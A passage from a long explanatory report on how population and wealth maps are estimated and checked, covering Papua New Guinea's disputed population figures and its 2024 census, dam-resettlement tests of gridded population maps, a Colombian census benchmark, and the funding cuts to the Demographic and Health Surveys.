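2. Measure the buildings in those areas from satellite images, and work out the number of people per building for each type of settlement.
3. Measure the buildings in every other area, and multiply by the ratio for its type of settlement.
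4. Add up all the areas.

Suppose a sample finds an average of 6 people per building in towns and 5 in villages, and satellite images show 200,000 town buildings and 1.6 million village buildings. The estimated population is 1.2 million plus 8 million, or 9.2 million. If the true village average is 4, the estimate is 1.6 million too high. Overestimating by one person per building in towns would add only 200,000, so the village average matters far more in a mostly rural country.

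The ratio is hard to estimate for a single place. Leasure, Jochem and colleagues (2020) used this approach in Nigeria in *National population mapping from sparse survey data*. Their estimates of population density in places left out of training were off by about 43% on average. These errors largely cancel in a national total if they are unrelated.

Sheds are a different problem because they can cause the same error everywhere. If a village of 100 people has 20 homes and 20 sheds that look like homes from above, an analyst who multiplies all 40 structures by a household size of 5 gets 200 people. Nationally, 2 million homes with five people each hold 10 million people, and mistaking 1.4 million sheds for homes would raise the estimate to 17 million.

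The bottom-up method can avoid this because it divides the people counted by all the structures in the image, including sheds. That gives 2.5 people per structure, and the correct total of 100 people for 40 structures. Sheds cause an error only if they are more or less common in the places nobody counted. A village with 20 homes and 30 sheds would be estimated at 125 people.

Trees can also push the estimate up. If a village of 200 people has 40 houses and the satellite can see only 10 of them, the ratio is 20 people per building. Applying that ratio to a village in open country where all 40 houses are visible gives 800 people instead of 200.

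### The leaked figure

On 15 November 2022, UNFPA and the National Statistical Office presented the method to provincial and district planners. Weeks later, *The Australian* newspaper reported that an unpublished UNFPA study estimated the population at about 17 million, compared with an official figure of 9.4 million.

According to Loop PNG's *PNG needs census*, the 9.4 million was itself a projection rather than a count, made by the country's National Research Institute, whose researchers called it conservative. The National's *Leaked report of PNG population an assumption, says Marape* reports that Prime Minister James Marape called the 17 million "an assumption" and said the statistical office thought the true number was between 9 and 11 million. UNFPA's country representative said the 17 million figure had leaked before the government could finish reviewing it.

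One reason to doubt 17 million needs no knowledge of the model. Lowy Institute's *PNG needs census not more population estimates* calculates that the population would have had to grow by 5.5% a year since 2000. The same calculation for the other figures gives:

| Figure | Year it describes | Implied yearly growth since the 2000 census |
|---|---|---|
| About 17 million (leaked) | 2022 | 5.5% |
| 11.78 million (published estimate) | 2021 | 4.0% |
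| 10.19 million (census) | 2024 | 2.8% |
| 9.4 million (projection) | 2022 | 2.7% |

The population grew by about 2.8% a year between the 1980 and 2000 censuses, which makes the 17 million figure very hard to believe. Even the published estimate requires growth to have sped up a lot. The calculation assumes that the 2000 census was complete, but the statistical office now says that census missed more people than later ones, which would make the growth rates in the table too high.

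The most sensitive number was income per person, which The National reports would have fallen from 7,110 kina a year to 3,896 under the leaked population figure. Nobody would have been poorer, since the same output would have been divided among more people. But the Lowy Institute article says the country would have dropped from the World Bank's lower-middle-income group to its low-income group, and the ratios of doctors and police to population would also have fallen. The same output divided among 11.78 million people would be about 5,670 kina each, and among 10.19 million about 6,560.

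### The data behind the published estimate

The statistical office and UNFPA published a revised estimate of 11,781,559 for 2021, documented in WorldPop's *Modelled Population Estimates for Papua New Guinea, version 1.0* (27 July 2023). *Estimating small area population from health intervention campaign surveys* (Nnanatu, Bonnie and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in more detail.

Most of the field data came from Rotarians Against Malaria, a charity that gives out bednets across the country. It aims to visit each village once every three years, and lists the people in every household beforehand so that each gets enough nets. Its lists from 2019 to 2021 covered 17,788 census units, the smallest areas that census-takers use. The lists had no GPS coordinates, and the researchers could match only 15,468 of the units to the official boundaries. The statistical office's 2021 listing of urban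 buildings and their residents covered 1,959 units, 524 of which were already in the malaria data.

Together, the two sources covered 16,903 of the 32,100 census units and about 52% of the land. The sample was unusually large for this kind of work and mostly rural, since about 14,900 of the units had only a bednet survey. But the gaps were not random. The charity skipped some villages because they were too remote or money ran short, so the model had to estimate the populations of many of the places that differ most from the surveyed ones.

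The researchers measured buildings using images from the satellite company Planet with a resolution of about 5 metres. Software scored each pixel on how likely it was to show a building, and the researchers added up the scores in each census unit. The model's "number of buildings" therefore measures how much building the software detected, and it doesn't distinguish homes from sheds.

The software missed many houses in the forest. *Small area population estimation from health intervention campaign surveys*, a poster by the same team, shows a place in the Middle Sepik where the malaria survey recorded 891 people but the satellite detected very little settlement. To correct for this, Nnanatu and colleagues first predicted how much building each unit should have, using 13 variables such as slope, rainfall and distance to roads and schools, along with the unit's location, settlement type and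 province. They then divided the number of people counted by this prediction, modelled that ratio with 15 variables, and multiplied the predicted ratio by the predicted amount of building to get each unit's population.

If the images show 10 houses in one forest village and 30 in similar villages, the first step moves the 10 towards 30, which removes the implausible ratio of people to buildings. This step can't recover houses that the images miss in every forest village, because it learns from the same images. But that shortfall largely cancels when the model applies the forest ratio of people to buildings to other forest villages, as does the effect of counting sheds in all villages.

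The evidence that the correction works is mixed. In simulations where the researchers knew the true population and removed buildings at random, it cut the error in the total by 32% to 73%. In the real data it cut the error by about 32%. But when they tested predictions on a random fifth of the surveyed units, which they had hidden from the model, the correlation between true and predicted density was 0.86 with the correction and 0.87 without it. The average error in density was far lower with the correction, but the two models divide people by different measures of building, so those errors are not on the same scale. As with wealth maps, a random test also provides little evidence about accuracy in remote areas that no survey reached.

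### From 17 million to 11.8 million

Neither the government nor UNFPA appears to have explained publicly what changed. The Lowy Institute article describes a "gag order" on the first study, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Mapping the Unseen* says the government, elected on promises of development, suppressed the study.

The correction for hidden houses is a more likely explanation for the drop than new field data, which probably isn't the cause because UNFPA had already named the same two sources in November 2022. Nnanatu and colleagues found that a model without the correction gave higher estimates for most provinces, as one would expect if the first version had mistaken tree cover for crowded houses. However, they don't say that this model produced the 17 million, and they give no national total for it in the main text.

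A technical revision and political pressure could both have played a part. The government's acceptance of 11.78 million would be odd if it had wanted only a convenient number, because that figure was above the range Marape had given in public and implied an income per person about 20% lower than the official figure.

According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs article, census officials argued that outside dense towns, house-like structures are not a reliable stand-in for households. This is a strong argument against multiplying structures by an average household size, but a weaker one against the published model, which takes its ratio of people to structures from villages where somebody counted the people. Officials could still be right if the uncounted villages have more empty houses or sheds than the counted ones, and the article does not report that anyone has checked.

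### A range that was too narrow

The published estimate had a 95% credible interval of 11.64 to 12.03 million, meaning there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range if the model is right. That is a very narrow range for a country whose rival estimates differed by millions.

Unrelated errors in individual census units mostly cancel out in a national total, but a bias shared by all the units does not. The average census unit has about 367 people in the estimate. If the model were wrong by 43% in each of the 15,197 unsurveyed units, as in Nigeria, and the errors were unrelated, the total would be off by only about 20,000 people. If it were 10% too high in every unit, the total would be about 560,000 too high. The published interval is wider than the 20,000 figure would imply, but it mainly reflects errors that can be detected in the model's own data. WorldPop warns in the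 release that systematic biases "are most likely to remain". Nnanatu and colleagues also passed only the average prediction of buildings from the first step of the model to the second, leaving out its uncertainty.

The interval would not reflect bias in the counts themselves. A household that expects nets according to its size has a reason to report extra members, and a village family may list a son who now lives in Port Moresby, where the urban listing counts him again. In the 524 units that had both surveys, neither gave consistently higher counts, which is some evidence against exaggeration. But those units were in urban areas, and nobody has published a similar comparison for the villages.

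### The 2024 census

The census began on 17 June 2024 and was supposed to take about two weeks, but it ran until October. The government had cut the census budget from 300 million kina to about 150 million. Faa and Gunga (2024), in *No one has been able to determine Papua New Guinea's population*, found that most provinces had not started collecting data by the end of the first week. A supervisor in Port Moresby told them that his team had no tablets, wrote the answers on paper and sent them by WhatsApp. In August, BenarNews' *PNG census woes deepen as unpaid enumerators withhold data* (2024) reported that some census workers were withholding their forms until the government paid them.

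Marape launched the census result on 30 October 2025. PNG National Statistical Office's *2024 National Population Census Final Figures* (2025) gives a population of 10,185,363, after what the office calls extensive checking and editing. The form had six questions, on name, relationship to the head of the household, sex, age, marital status and citizenship. RNZ's *Papua New Guinea's population surpasses 10 million, census data reveals* (2025) quotes the academic Michael Kabuni, who had written that the census failed to meet UN standards. A short form doesn't by itself make a head count wrong and may help to finish one, but it leaves out the questions on births, deaths and migration that demographers could use to check whether the count is plausible.

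The long duration is a bigger worry for the total. The census was meant to record people where they were on the night of 16 June, but someone who moved between July and September could have been counted twice or missed. Census workers also visited only 30,419 units, about 1,700 fewer than the 32,100 in WorldPop's data. If the missing units exist and average 335 people each, as the visited ones do, they hold about 560,000 people, a third of the difference between the two totals. The office may instead have merged units or dropped empty ones since 2021.

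The two figures disagree much more in some regions than in others:

| Region | Modelled estimate, 2021 | Census, 2024 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlands | 4.57 million | 3.63 million | −20% |
| Islands | 1.76 million | 1.48 million | −16% |
| Momase (north coast) | 3.04 million | 2.75 million | −9% |
| Southern, including Port Moresby | 2.41 million | 2.32 million | −4% |
| Whole country | 11.78 million | 10.19 million | −14% |

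The Highlands account for nearly 60% of the gap. Parts of the region are remote and some provinces have ethnic conflicts, so census workers may have missed people there. The table is also consistent with the modelled estimate being too high in the countryside and about right in the region with the capital.

The true disagreement is larger than 14%, because the population presumably grew between 2021 and 2024. At the census's growth rate of 2.6% a year, 10.19 million in 2024 means about 9.4 million in 2021, so the modelled estimate is 25% higher. The 9.4 million figure matches older projections rather well. *Estimating the population of Papua New Guinea in 2020* (Bourke and Allen, 2021) extended the 2000 census at three different growth rates and arrived at 8.8 to 9.6 million for mid-2020.

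The model's estimates for unsurveyed places probably don't explain the whole difference. If surveyed and unsurveyed units are about equally large, 6.2 million of the 11.78 million people come from surveyed units. If the survey counts and the census were both right, the unsurveyed units held about 3.2 million people in 2021, and the model's estimate of 5.6 million was 73% too high. An error that large is possible in remote areas, but it seems more likely that the malaria surveys overcounted, the census undercounted, or both. Comparing the two counts unit by unit would show where they differ, and the statistical office has the data to do this.

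### Who made a number official

The government controlled each step. It reviewed the first estimate before anyone could publish it, and the National Statistician, John Igitoi, signed the foreword to both the 2021 estimate and the census. PNG National Statistical Office's *National Population Estimate 2021* says that the estimate does not replace a census, which remains the most reliable source, but in practice it replaced one for two years. WorldPop's *New National Statistics* reports that the government adopted the estimates and used them for planning, including planning the census. Officials also based population projections up to 2050 on them. The series in PNG National Statistical Office's *Population Projections* begins at 13.25 million, about 3 million more than the census found.

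After the census, Marape said the size of the population was "no longer an estimate", according to PNG Haus Bung's *PNG's population growth a concern for government*. UNFPA, which had helped produce the earlier figure of 11.78 million, congratulated the government and did not mention that figure in its announcement, *10 million Population confirmed for Papua New Guinea* (2025). But Mambon (2025) called the accuracy of the census debatable in *Unwanted births and fertility in Papua New Guinea*. In October 2025 the statistical office was still planning to evaluate the census, according to its slides, *Papua New Guinea 2024 Population Census*.

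The choice of figure affects funding and electoral districts. If the government shared out 100 million kina by population, the Highlands would get 38.8 million under the modelled estimate and 35.7 million under the census, while the Southern region would get 2.3 million more under the census. An electoral district's population may differ from the average by at most 20%. The government created seven new districts in 2022 using the 2011 census, and RNZ's *Papua New Guinea's electoral integrity under scrutiny ahead of 2027 polls* reports that further changes depend on the new count. Local figures also matter in emergencies. After a landslide buried a village in Enga province in May 2024, estimates of the dead ranged from a couple of hundred to more than 2,000, partly because nobody knew how many people had lived there.

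Other governments have accepted modelled figures with less trouble. South Sudan, which had not held a census since 2008, approved a WorldPop estimate as an official statistic. Burkina Faso's statistics institute counted most of the country in 2019 and used a model only for the areas in the north and east that census workers could not safely finish. Papua New Guinea could have used a model in a similar way for the places its census did not reach, but it would first have had to identify them.

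## Checking population maps against dam resettlement records and a Colombian census

Most population maps do not build a total from sample counts, as WorldPop did in Papua New Guinea. They take a census total for each district as given and only decide where in the district those people live. This is the top-down method, and it uses one formula:

people in a square = district's census total × weight of the square ÷ sum of the weights of all the district's squares

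The maps differ in how they set the weights. The Gridded Population of the World (GWP) gives equal areas the same weight, so it spreads people evenly. According to *Scaling and Population Loss in Mexican Urban Centres* (2025), the European Commission's GHS-POP weights each square by the volume of its buildings, while WorldPop's global map uses a random forest with many inputs.

The weights only divide up a district's fixed total, so the method can put people in the wrong square but can't change that total. In one rural area tested for *Mapping the world population one building at a time* (2017), the settlement map behind GHS-POP found only 4% of the buildings. Suppose a district of 10,000 people has a town, with 7,000 people in 1,400 buildings, and a valley, with 3,000 people in 600 buildings. If a satellite map finds all 1,400 buildings in the town but only 4% of those in the valley, or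 24, the method puts about 170 people in the valley (10,000 × 24 ÷ 1,424) and the other 9,830 in the town. If only the town has electric light, an electricity map that uses these figures would put access at 98% instead of 70%.

### Counting people before a valley floods

To check such a map, researchers need a count that does not come from the census. Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, took theirs from dam projects. Before a government floods a valley it has to move the residents, and it usually counts them because it owes them compensation. The comparison had five steps:

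1. Take the register of the International Commission on Large Dams, which lists about 62,000 dams but gives the number of people resettled for only 2,699 reservoirs.
2. Keep reservoirs larger than 1 km² whose dams were finished in 1980 or later and whose land had fewer than 1,500 people per km². Drop those that cross a border or enlarge an older reservoir. This left 307 reservoirs in 35 countries, 203 of them in China.
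3. Match each reservoir to its outline, and choose the population map for a year five to nine years before the dam was finished, when most residents should still have been there.
4. Add up the people the map places inside the outline and multiply by 1.23, because the outlines, mostly drawn from satellite images, are on average 18.8% smaller than the official reservoir areas.
5. Add up the results for all reservoirs and compare them with the total number of people reported as resettled.

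All five maps in the test showed far fewer people than the resettlement records. The other two maps are GRUMP, an older map, and LandScan, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The last column of the table, calculated from Láng-Ritter and colleagues' supplementary data, shows a single case, the Na Hang dam in northern Vietnam, which was completed in 2008 and displaced 4,000 people.

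| Map | Reservoirs tested | Shortfall over all of them | People the map places in the Na Hang valley in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldPop | 63 | −53% | 6,800 |
| GWP | 63 | −65% | 3,200 |
| GRUMP | 112 | −67% | 3,300 |
| LandScan | 63 | −68% | 7,200 |
| GHS-POP | 307 | −84% | 240 |

The maps cover different years, so the researchers could not test them all on the same reservoirs. Only 33 reservoirs had figures from all five maps, and GHS-POP gave the lowest estimate for each. The researchers found no clear link between the size of the error and a country's income or level of electrification. However, *Addressing bias in national population density models*, a study of rural Senegal, warns that night-light inputs bias population maps towards towns.

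Each percentage is a ratio of two totals, so a few very large reservoirs can largely determine it. The largest in the sample displaced 900,000 people, about a quarter of everyone in the study, while the median reservoir displaced 1,864. Without the Chinese reservoirs, GRUMP's shortfall shrank from 67% to 12%, while WorldPop's grew from 53% to 71% because its estimate for the largest one had been very accurate. The researchers recommend WorldPop for large-scale work because it had the smallest shortfall, but that ranking depends heavily on the Chinese reservoirs. They also report that WorldPop's shortfall fell from about 80% in the maps for 2000 to 32% in those for 2010, but this is weak evidence of improvement because only six reservoirs have a 2010 map.

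### The case against a missing half

Láng-Ritter and colleagues concluded that even the best map underestimates the rural population by half. Because all five maps underestimated it, they thought the most likely cause was the census data the maps share, and they asked whether the UN's world total might be missing a significant number of people. Newspapers reported that there might be billions more people on Earth than previously thought.

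Uhl, Thomson and colleagues rejected this in *Reply to: Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*. They belong to POPGRID, a group that includes the producers of several of the maps, so they have an interest in the outcome but also know how the maps work. Their main objection is that such maps are most likely to fail in flooded valleys. The models assume that lakes and rivers never change, and they contain no record of buildings since demolished or flooded. If a map for 2000 uses a water outline from 2015, a valley flooded in 2008 already counts as a lake, and the model places its residents elsewhere in the district.

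This explains some of the shortfall, but probably not all. Four of the five maps placed thousands of people on the future bed of the Na Hang reservoir, so they cannot have treated it as water.

The reply also says that the people in the sample make up less than 0.05% of the world's population, and that percentage errors for such small groups exaggerate the problem. Láng-Ritter and colleagues also did not check whether the maps still place people on the water after a valley has flooded, which would be an error in the other direction.

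In a separate reply, *Billions uncounted?*, Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026) question the timing and boundaries of the comparison. Germany's Brombachsee project took almost 30 years from start to finish, and the authorities bought the settlements early on, so a map for ten years before completion could correctly show an empty valley and still count as an error. At another German dam, the Rothsee, about 13 people lived in the area, so a map showing seven would be off by only six people but have an error of 46%. The reservoir outlines are also too small by varying amounts, so one fixed factor of 1.23 can't match each count to the right piece of land.

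These objections weaken the results for single countries more than the overall figure. The overall shortfall depends mostly on large reservoirs, so a dam that displaced 13 people hardly affects it. The 1.23 factor raises the maps' counts, and without it WorldPop's shortfall would be 62% instead of 53%. Láng-Ritter and colleagues repeated the test with maps from 10 to 14 years before completion. Most results barely changed, though LandScan's shortfall fell from 68% to 42% when one large reservoir dropped out. This check would miss a project like the Brombachsee, where people left much earlier.

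The resettlement counts may be wrong too. Láng-Ritter and colleagues note that dam authorities may report too few people to play down the harm, which would make the maps' true shortfall larger. The counts could also be too high, because families who expect compensation have a reason to be on the list.

### Misplaced or missing

The most important objection is that a map can put people in the wrong place without leaving anyone out of the total. In the invented district above, the map undercounts the valley by 94%, but its district total still includes everyone. The dam study would record a huge shortfall there even if the census were perfect.

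A map that ignores satellite images and spreads a district's people evenly would also undercount people in reservoir areas, because reservoirs flood valley floors, where people in hilly country often live. Suppose a tenth of a district's land is valley floor and half of its 10,000 people live there. Spreading the correct total evenly would put 1,000 people on the valley floor instead of 5,000, a shortfall of 80%. A shortfall in all five maps is therefore not necessarily due to the census, since the maps also share the top-down method.

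The claim that the maps miss about half of rural residents is impossible to believe if taken literally. Koebe and colleagues calculate that it would mean 1 to 2.6 billion uncounted people. Their estimate is too low, because if the maps held only 47% of rural residents, the 3.24 billion counted in 2010 would imply a true rural population of about 7 billion.

Uhl and colleagues estimate that misplacement caused by reservoirs affects less than 2% of the world's rural population. In its summary of the reply, WorldPop gives a range of 1.2% to 1.9% and says that the differences between the maps largely disappear once the comparison extends five kilometres beyond the reservoirs. This is good evidence that the maps disagree about where people are, not how many there are. But the agreement over wider areas doesn't show that the census totals are right, because maps that divide up similar totals would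 agree over a wide enough area even if those totals were too low. The 2% estimate also covers only reservoirs, so it doesn't include people the maps misplace in forests or scattered hamlets elsewhere.

Before publication, a reviewer warned that the paper overreached by applying its findings to rural areas as a whole (*Peer Review File*, 2025). In response, Láng-Ritter and colleagues added a statement to the paper that their reservoirs were not a statistically representative sample, but they kept the claim about half the rural population.

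On 24 November 2026 they also added a note to Aalto University's press release, *“Significant proportion” of world's rural population missing from global estimates*. The note says that the study gives no figure for the world total, and that although many people may be mapped in the wrong place, "it does not mean they have not been counted at all". The text above the note still describes population censuses as the root cause.

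The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that top-down maps can be badly wrong about a particular valley, and GHS-POP's older rural maps look especially poor. Evidence from places without dams also points to local errors. In Mexican metropolitan areas, *Scaling and Population Loss in Mexican Urban Centres* found that GHS-POP put too many people in the centres and too few at the edges. Thomson, Leasure and colleagues (2022) traced errors in individual squares of WorldPop's global map to its training data, which average population density over large census units. A model trained only on averages of villages and the fields around them has little chance of learning how dense a village is. They recommend measuring accuracy at the scale at which people will use the map.

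### A clinic and a national budget

Whether a misplaced population matters depends on the decision. Suppose a health ministry builds a clinic wherever 2,500 people live within five kilometres. The valley in the example has 3,000 people and qualifies, but the map shows 170, so the ministry builds nothing. If the map had placed the villagers just one or two kilometres up the hillside, most of them would still be within five kilometres and the clinic would go ahead. But a planner deciding whom to evacuate from a flood would need the map to show them in the right square.

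Neither case would affect a finance ministry that shares out money by district, because the district's total is still 10,000. It should worry about undercounting in the census instead. Colombia's 2018 census covered 91.5% of the population, but less than 69% in the worst-covered tenth of local areas. If the government shared out money by the raw counts, an area with 69% coverage would get about a quarter less than it should. A top-down map can't reveal this, because it starts from the same count.

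### Colombia's census as a known answer

The Colombian figures come from Darin, Kashyap and Leasure (2025), *How Accurate Are High Resolution Settlement Maps at Predicting Population Counts*. The paper tests the bottom-up method, which WorldPop used in Papua New Guinea, in a country whose population was already known. Earlier studies could only check their estimates against a held-back part of a small sample, which shows the error for single places but not for whole municipalities.

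Census teams in Colombia recorded how complete their count was in each of 551,028 enumeration areas. Darin and colleagues kept the 319,837 areas with at least 95% coverage. They trained models on the populations of 1,000 of these areas, picked at random, then predicted the populations of the rest and compared the results with the census. They did this with ten different samples and six satellite maps of settlements. Two of the maps, from Google and Microsoft, outline individual buildings, and the others show built-up land or land cover in coarser squares.

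They compared three models:

- The random forest learns people per unit of settled area from inputs such as night lights, building height and travel speed.
- The basic Bayesian model also estimates people per unit of settled area, but its structure is fixed in advance. It starts from a national average and adjusts it for the region, the department and how urban the place is, with smaller adjustments for local features. When it has few examples from one region, it stays closer to the average.
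- The calibrated Bayesian model adds a step. In the sampled areas it also uses the number of buildings that the census teams counted on the ground, so it can learn how far the satellite map is off. If the map shows 10 buildings in forest areas where teams counted 20, the model learns to double the map's figure in forests, and then estimates people per building.

The random forest did best when the data were detailed. Population predictions from it were most accurate with one of the two building maps in 19 of 24 combinations of region and settlement type. With coarser maps the calibrated Bayesian model was better, and it was also better for whole municipalities, whichever map it used:

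| Result | Random forest | Calibrated Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of errors in single enumeration areas | 167 people | 91 people |
| Typical error, using the best map for each setting | 35.3% | 31.4% |
| Typical bias for municipalities in Amazonia | −36% | −17% |

Darin and colleagues conclude that probabilistic models are better where data are scarce or biased. Their results only partly support this, because the basic Bayesian model, which had no building counts, typically overestimated municipal populations by 83%. The random forest also lacked building counts, because the researchers judged that it could not handle data that exist only for a sample. The test therefore can't separate the benefit of the Bayesian structure from the benefit of the extra fieldwork. The results give firmer support to the practical recommendation that teams who count people should also count buildings.

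Even the best combination, the calibrated model with Google's building data, worked well only for large areas. Its typical error was 32% for a municipality and 148% for a single enumeration area, where a few extra people can double a small count. With 10,000 sampled areas instead of 500, the average error across the models fell from 44% to 33% for municipalities and from 224% to 202% for enumeration areas. The main benefit of the larger sample was that results depended less on which areas were in it.

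The errors were largest in the forests of Amazonia and on the Pacific coast. In the most remote type of settlement, Google's map showed no buildings in 24% of the inhabited areas, which the researchers counted as predictions of zero people. The current version of the map behind GHS-POP missed 11% of these areas, fewer than any other map. This is a different measure from the 4% of buildings found in the 2017 test, but it is a reason not to assume that GHS-POP's failures at dams before 2010 apply to its newest maps.

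In parts of the country with poor census coverage, the average error was 91%, compared with 56% elsewhere. The error would probably be even larger in a real survey of a conflict zone, which would lack two advantages of the test: it could only use areas where the teams had eventually counted nearly everyone, and it drew its samples at random from the whole country.

### Embeddings from a foundation model

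If the inputs are the weak point, richer ones may help. *Geospatial foundation-model embeddings improve population estimation unevenly across space and scale* (Zhang, Cleary and colleagues, 2026) compares the output of Google's Population Dynamics Foundation Model with 23 conventional inputs such as night lights, buildings and roads. For each place, Google's model condenses data on web searches, maps, how busy locations are, weather and air quality into 330 numbers, called an embedding.

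They trained models on about 70% of the states in Brazil and Nigeria, or of the counties in the United States, and tested them on the rest, repeating this 100 times. Averaged over three types of model, the embeddings reduced the variation left unexplained by about 20%. For the random forest, R² was:

| Country | Conventional inputs | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Nigeria | 0.13 | 0.19 |
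| United States | 0.67 | 0.76 |

The embeddings tended to help most in large, less developed areas, where buildings and lights are less informative. But Nigeria gained the least of the three countries, and the better model there explained less than a fifth of the variation. This may be partly because people who rarely go online contribute little search data.

The Nigerian result is also hard to interpret because the populations treated as true were projected from census results on the assumption that every local government area in a state grows at the same rate. A model that correctly detected a fast-growing town would be scored as less accurate.

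The gains from the embeddings also depended on scale. When the researchers combined American postal areas into counties and held out one state at a time, the conventional inputs did better, with an R² of 0.75 against 0.66 for the embeddings. They say this is because Google computes the embeddings for one size of area and these do not average well, whereas anyone can recalculate a building count for a larger area. This test held out whole states instead of counties, so the greater distance from the training data may also explain part of the reversal.

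The study does not show how well the models would work in a country without a usable census. The researchers did not, for example, train a model in Brazil and run it in Nigeria. They always had population figures from other parts of the country they were testing, and Google computed the embeddings separately for each country. When they measured how well the models distributed people, they also scaled the predicted shares to a known total.

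## Ground surveys and oversight: who checks the maps and who can overrule them

Researchers measure a map's accuracy by comparing it with a survey or census, so the check is only as reliable as that source. For wealth, the main source is the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) programme, which began in 1984. According to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*, it has carried out more than 400 surveys in over 90 countries. The American company ICF runs the programme, and the US government paid most of its costs until 2025.

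### How the DHS collects its data

The DHS Program's *DHS Methodology* describes a sample drawn in two stages. Survey staff first choose enumeration areas, usually from census files, so that the sample represents each region and both urban and rural areas. They then make a new list of the households in each chosen area and select some of them. A typical survey covers 5,000 to 30,000 households, which is enough to describe the country, its urban and rural populations and its regions, but not its districts or villages.

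Interviewers for the DHS Program ask about possessions such as televisions and bicycles, the materials of the house, and the household's water and toilet. As the programme's *Wealth Index* explains, it combines the answers into a score and standardises it on each country's own sample, so the average is 0 in both Chad and Gabon. If a map rated every village in a country one standard deviation too rich, someone checking it against the published index could confirm the ranking but couldn't detect the error in level. To find it, they would have to score the households' original answers with the weights that the map's developers used in training.

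Field teams for the DHS Program record each survey cluster's position to within about 15 metres. To protect privacy, the programme then shifts the positions at random, by up to 2 km for urban clusters and 5 km for rural ones, according to its *GPS Data Collection*. Only 1% of rural clusters are shifted by up to 10 km, the limit that papers often quote for rural areas.

Even a 5 km shift is about twice the width of a 2.4 km map square. If every distance up to 5 km is equally likely, more than 70% of rural clusters end up in the wrong square. The DHS Program warns users not to measure exact distances from the published points. Averages for larger areas are affected much less, because the shifted points stay inside the same survey region and, since 2009, inside the same second-level administrative area where possible. A statistical office that kept the original coordinates could run a village-level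 check itself and publish only the result.

### What survey error does to a model's score

The survey noise that makes change hard to measure also lowers a map's score for a single year. If the survey's errors are random, the highest r² a perfect map could reach is

variance of true village wealth ÷ (variance of true village wealth + variance of the survey's error)

Suppose village wealth has a standard deviation of 1, households within a village also vary with a standard deviation of 1, and interviewers visit 26 homes in each village. The survey's error is then about 1 ÷ √26, or 0.2, and its variance is 0.04. Because of this error, even a perfect map would score only 1 ÷ 1.04, or 0.96, across the whole country, which is only slightly below 1. But rural villages resemble each other more. If their wealth has a standard deviation of 0.4, a perfect map would score 0.16 ÷ 0.20, or 0.80, among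 them, and a map that explained half of the true variation would score only 0.40. So the low scores within rural areas in earlier sections probably understate the models' accuracy a little.

As with population totals, random errors in the interviews mostly cancel when estimating the map's average error, but errors shared by all the interviews do not. If families across the region hide their motorbikes because they hope for aid, the survey makes the region look poorer than it is, and an accurate map would seem to overestimate wealth.

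Survey error can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If one team of interviewers rates houses too highly across a district, and the district's villages are split between the training and test data, the model can learn the team's mistake and score better by repeating it.

### The end of US funding and the partial return

US support for the Demographic and Health Surveys ended in February 2025, according to the DHS Program. Jerving (2026), in *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*, reports that the cancelled contract was worth $236.8 million and was meant to run from 2024 to 2029. Our World in Data counted 23 countries where surveys were being prepared or were in the field. In ten of them, including Nigeria, Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, interviewers had already collected the data but the analysis was unfinished.

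Abdel Ghany (2026), in *Written evidence* to a committee of the UK Parliament, counts 25 surveys in progress and about 60 planned surveys affected. In the first half of 2025, the website still worked for registered users, but researchers could not request data for new projects. Some shared datasets without permission because they feared the archive would disappear.

In July 2025 the Gates Foundation gave ICF $39 million for 35 months, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. The archive reopened, and ICF began to finish interrupted surveys. The two grants total about $15 million a year, compared with $47 million a year under the former US contract. Countries and other donors, such as the World Bank and UNICEF, also pay for individual surveys.

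By May 2026, 15 surveys were under way and ICF had released six new datasets in six months, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). At the end of August, Abdel Ghany said the grants covered survey work in fewer than 15 priority countries. Training for national staff and research on survey methods had stopped, and ICF had paused its revision of the core questionnaire. The Gates grant ends in June 2028, and no long-term funder has come forward. A UN task force plans to report on long-term solutions in March 2027.

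Some surveys never depended on American money. *Lessons from one of the world's largest health surveys* (Ray, 2026) describes an Indian survey of nearly 679,000 households in 715 districts, whose results were released in 2026. The poorest countries are most at risk. At the meeting PRB reported on, one speaker warned that if the programme splits into separate national efforts, better-resourced countries will carry on and others will drop out. Wealth maps would then lose their ground truth in the places where models already have the least support.

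Population maps would get worse too. The UN's population estimates use DHS data on births and deaths. In the least developed countries, the DHS supplies 57% of the data on deaths of children under five and 24% of the data on fertility. When a census is old, top-down maps often start from such projections, so errors in the projections would pass into every square of the map.

### Why better image models still need surveys

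Even a better model can't extract information that an image doesn't contain, such as the overall level of wealth in a new country. Without a survey in that country, nobody would know whether the model was better there.

The DHS Program uses statistical modelling to map 12 indicators in squares 5 km wide. It says these estimates are less accurate than high-quality survey data, but suggests them as a possible alternative to very large samples. India, for example, surveys roughly 950 households per district. At that rate, a country with 100 districts would need 95,000 interviews, several times the size of a normal DHS. Few governments can afford this, so models are useful, but they still need a survey of ordinary size to set the overall level of their estimates.

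Software could make surveys quicker. A standard DHS takes 18 to 20 months, with fieldwork finished by about month 11. ICF is developing tools to process the data and draft the report, which could shorten the eight months between the last interview and the printed report but would not reduce the number of interviews. In a test, one tool's first draft of a 16-chapter report on Lesotho was 86% accurate when compared with the real one.

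The supply of reliable data is shrinking. Andrew Tatem, who leads WorldPop, said at a webinar that the most recent round of censuses missed about a third of the world's population (WorldPop, *From Missing Censuses to Smarter Decisions*, 2026).

### How to design a local check

A government can run a small survey before using a map in a region where nobody has tested it. The survey sites should be a random sample of the places where the government will use the map, because a model that is accurate in other countries, or in districts with good roads, may not be accurate there. ICF International's *Demographic and Health Survey Sampling and Household Listing Manual* (2012) lists full coverage and probability sampling among its general principles, and both apply here.

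The number of sites depends on what the government wants to learn. Suppose it subtracts surveyed wealth from predicted wealth at each site and averages the differences to estimate the map's bias. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × (standard deviation of the differences) ÷ √(number of sites)

With all its training data, Tempov has an R² of 0.63, which implies that the differences have a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a scale where village wealth has a standard deviation of 1. The table also shows the resulting margin on an estimated poverty rate if about half of the villages are below the line. The last column shows the margin on exclusion error for an aid programme aimed at the poorest fifth of villages, if the map misses 30% of them.

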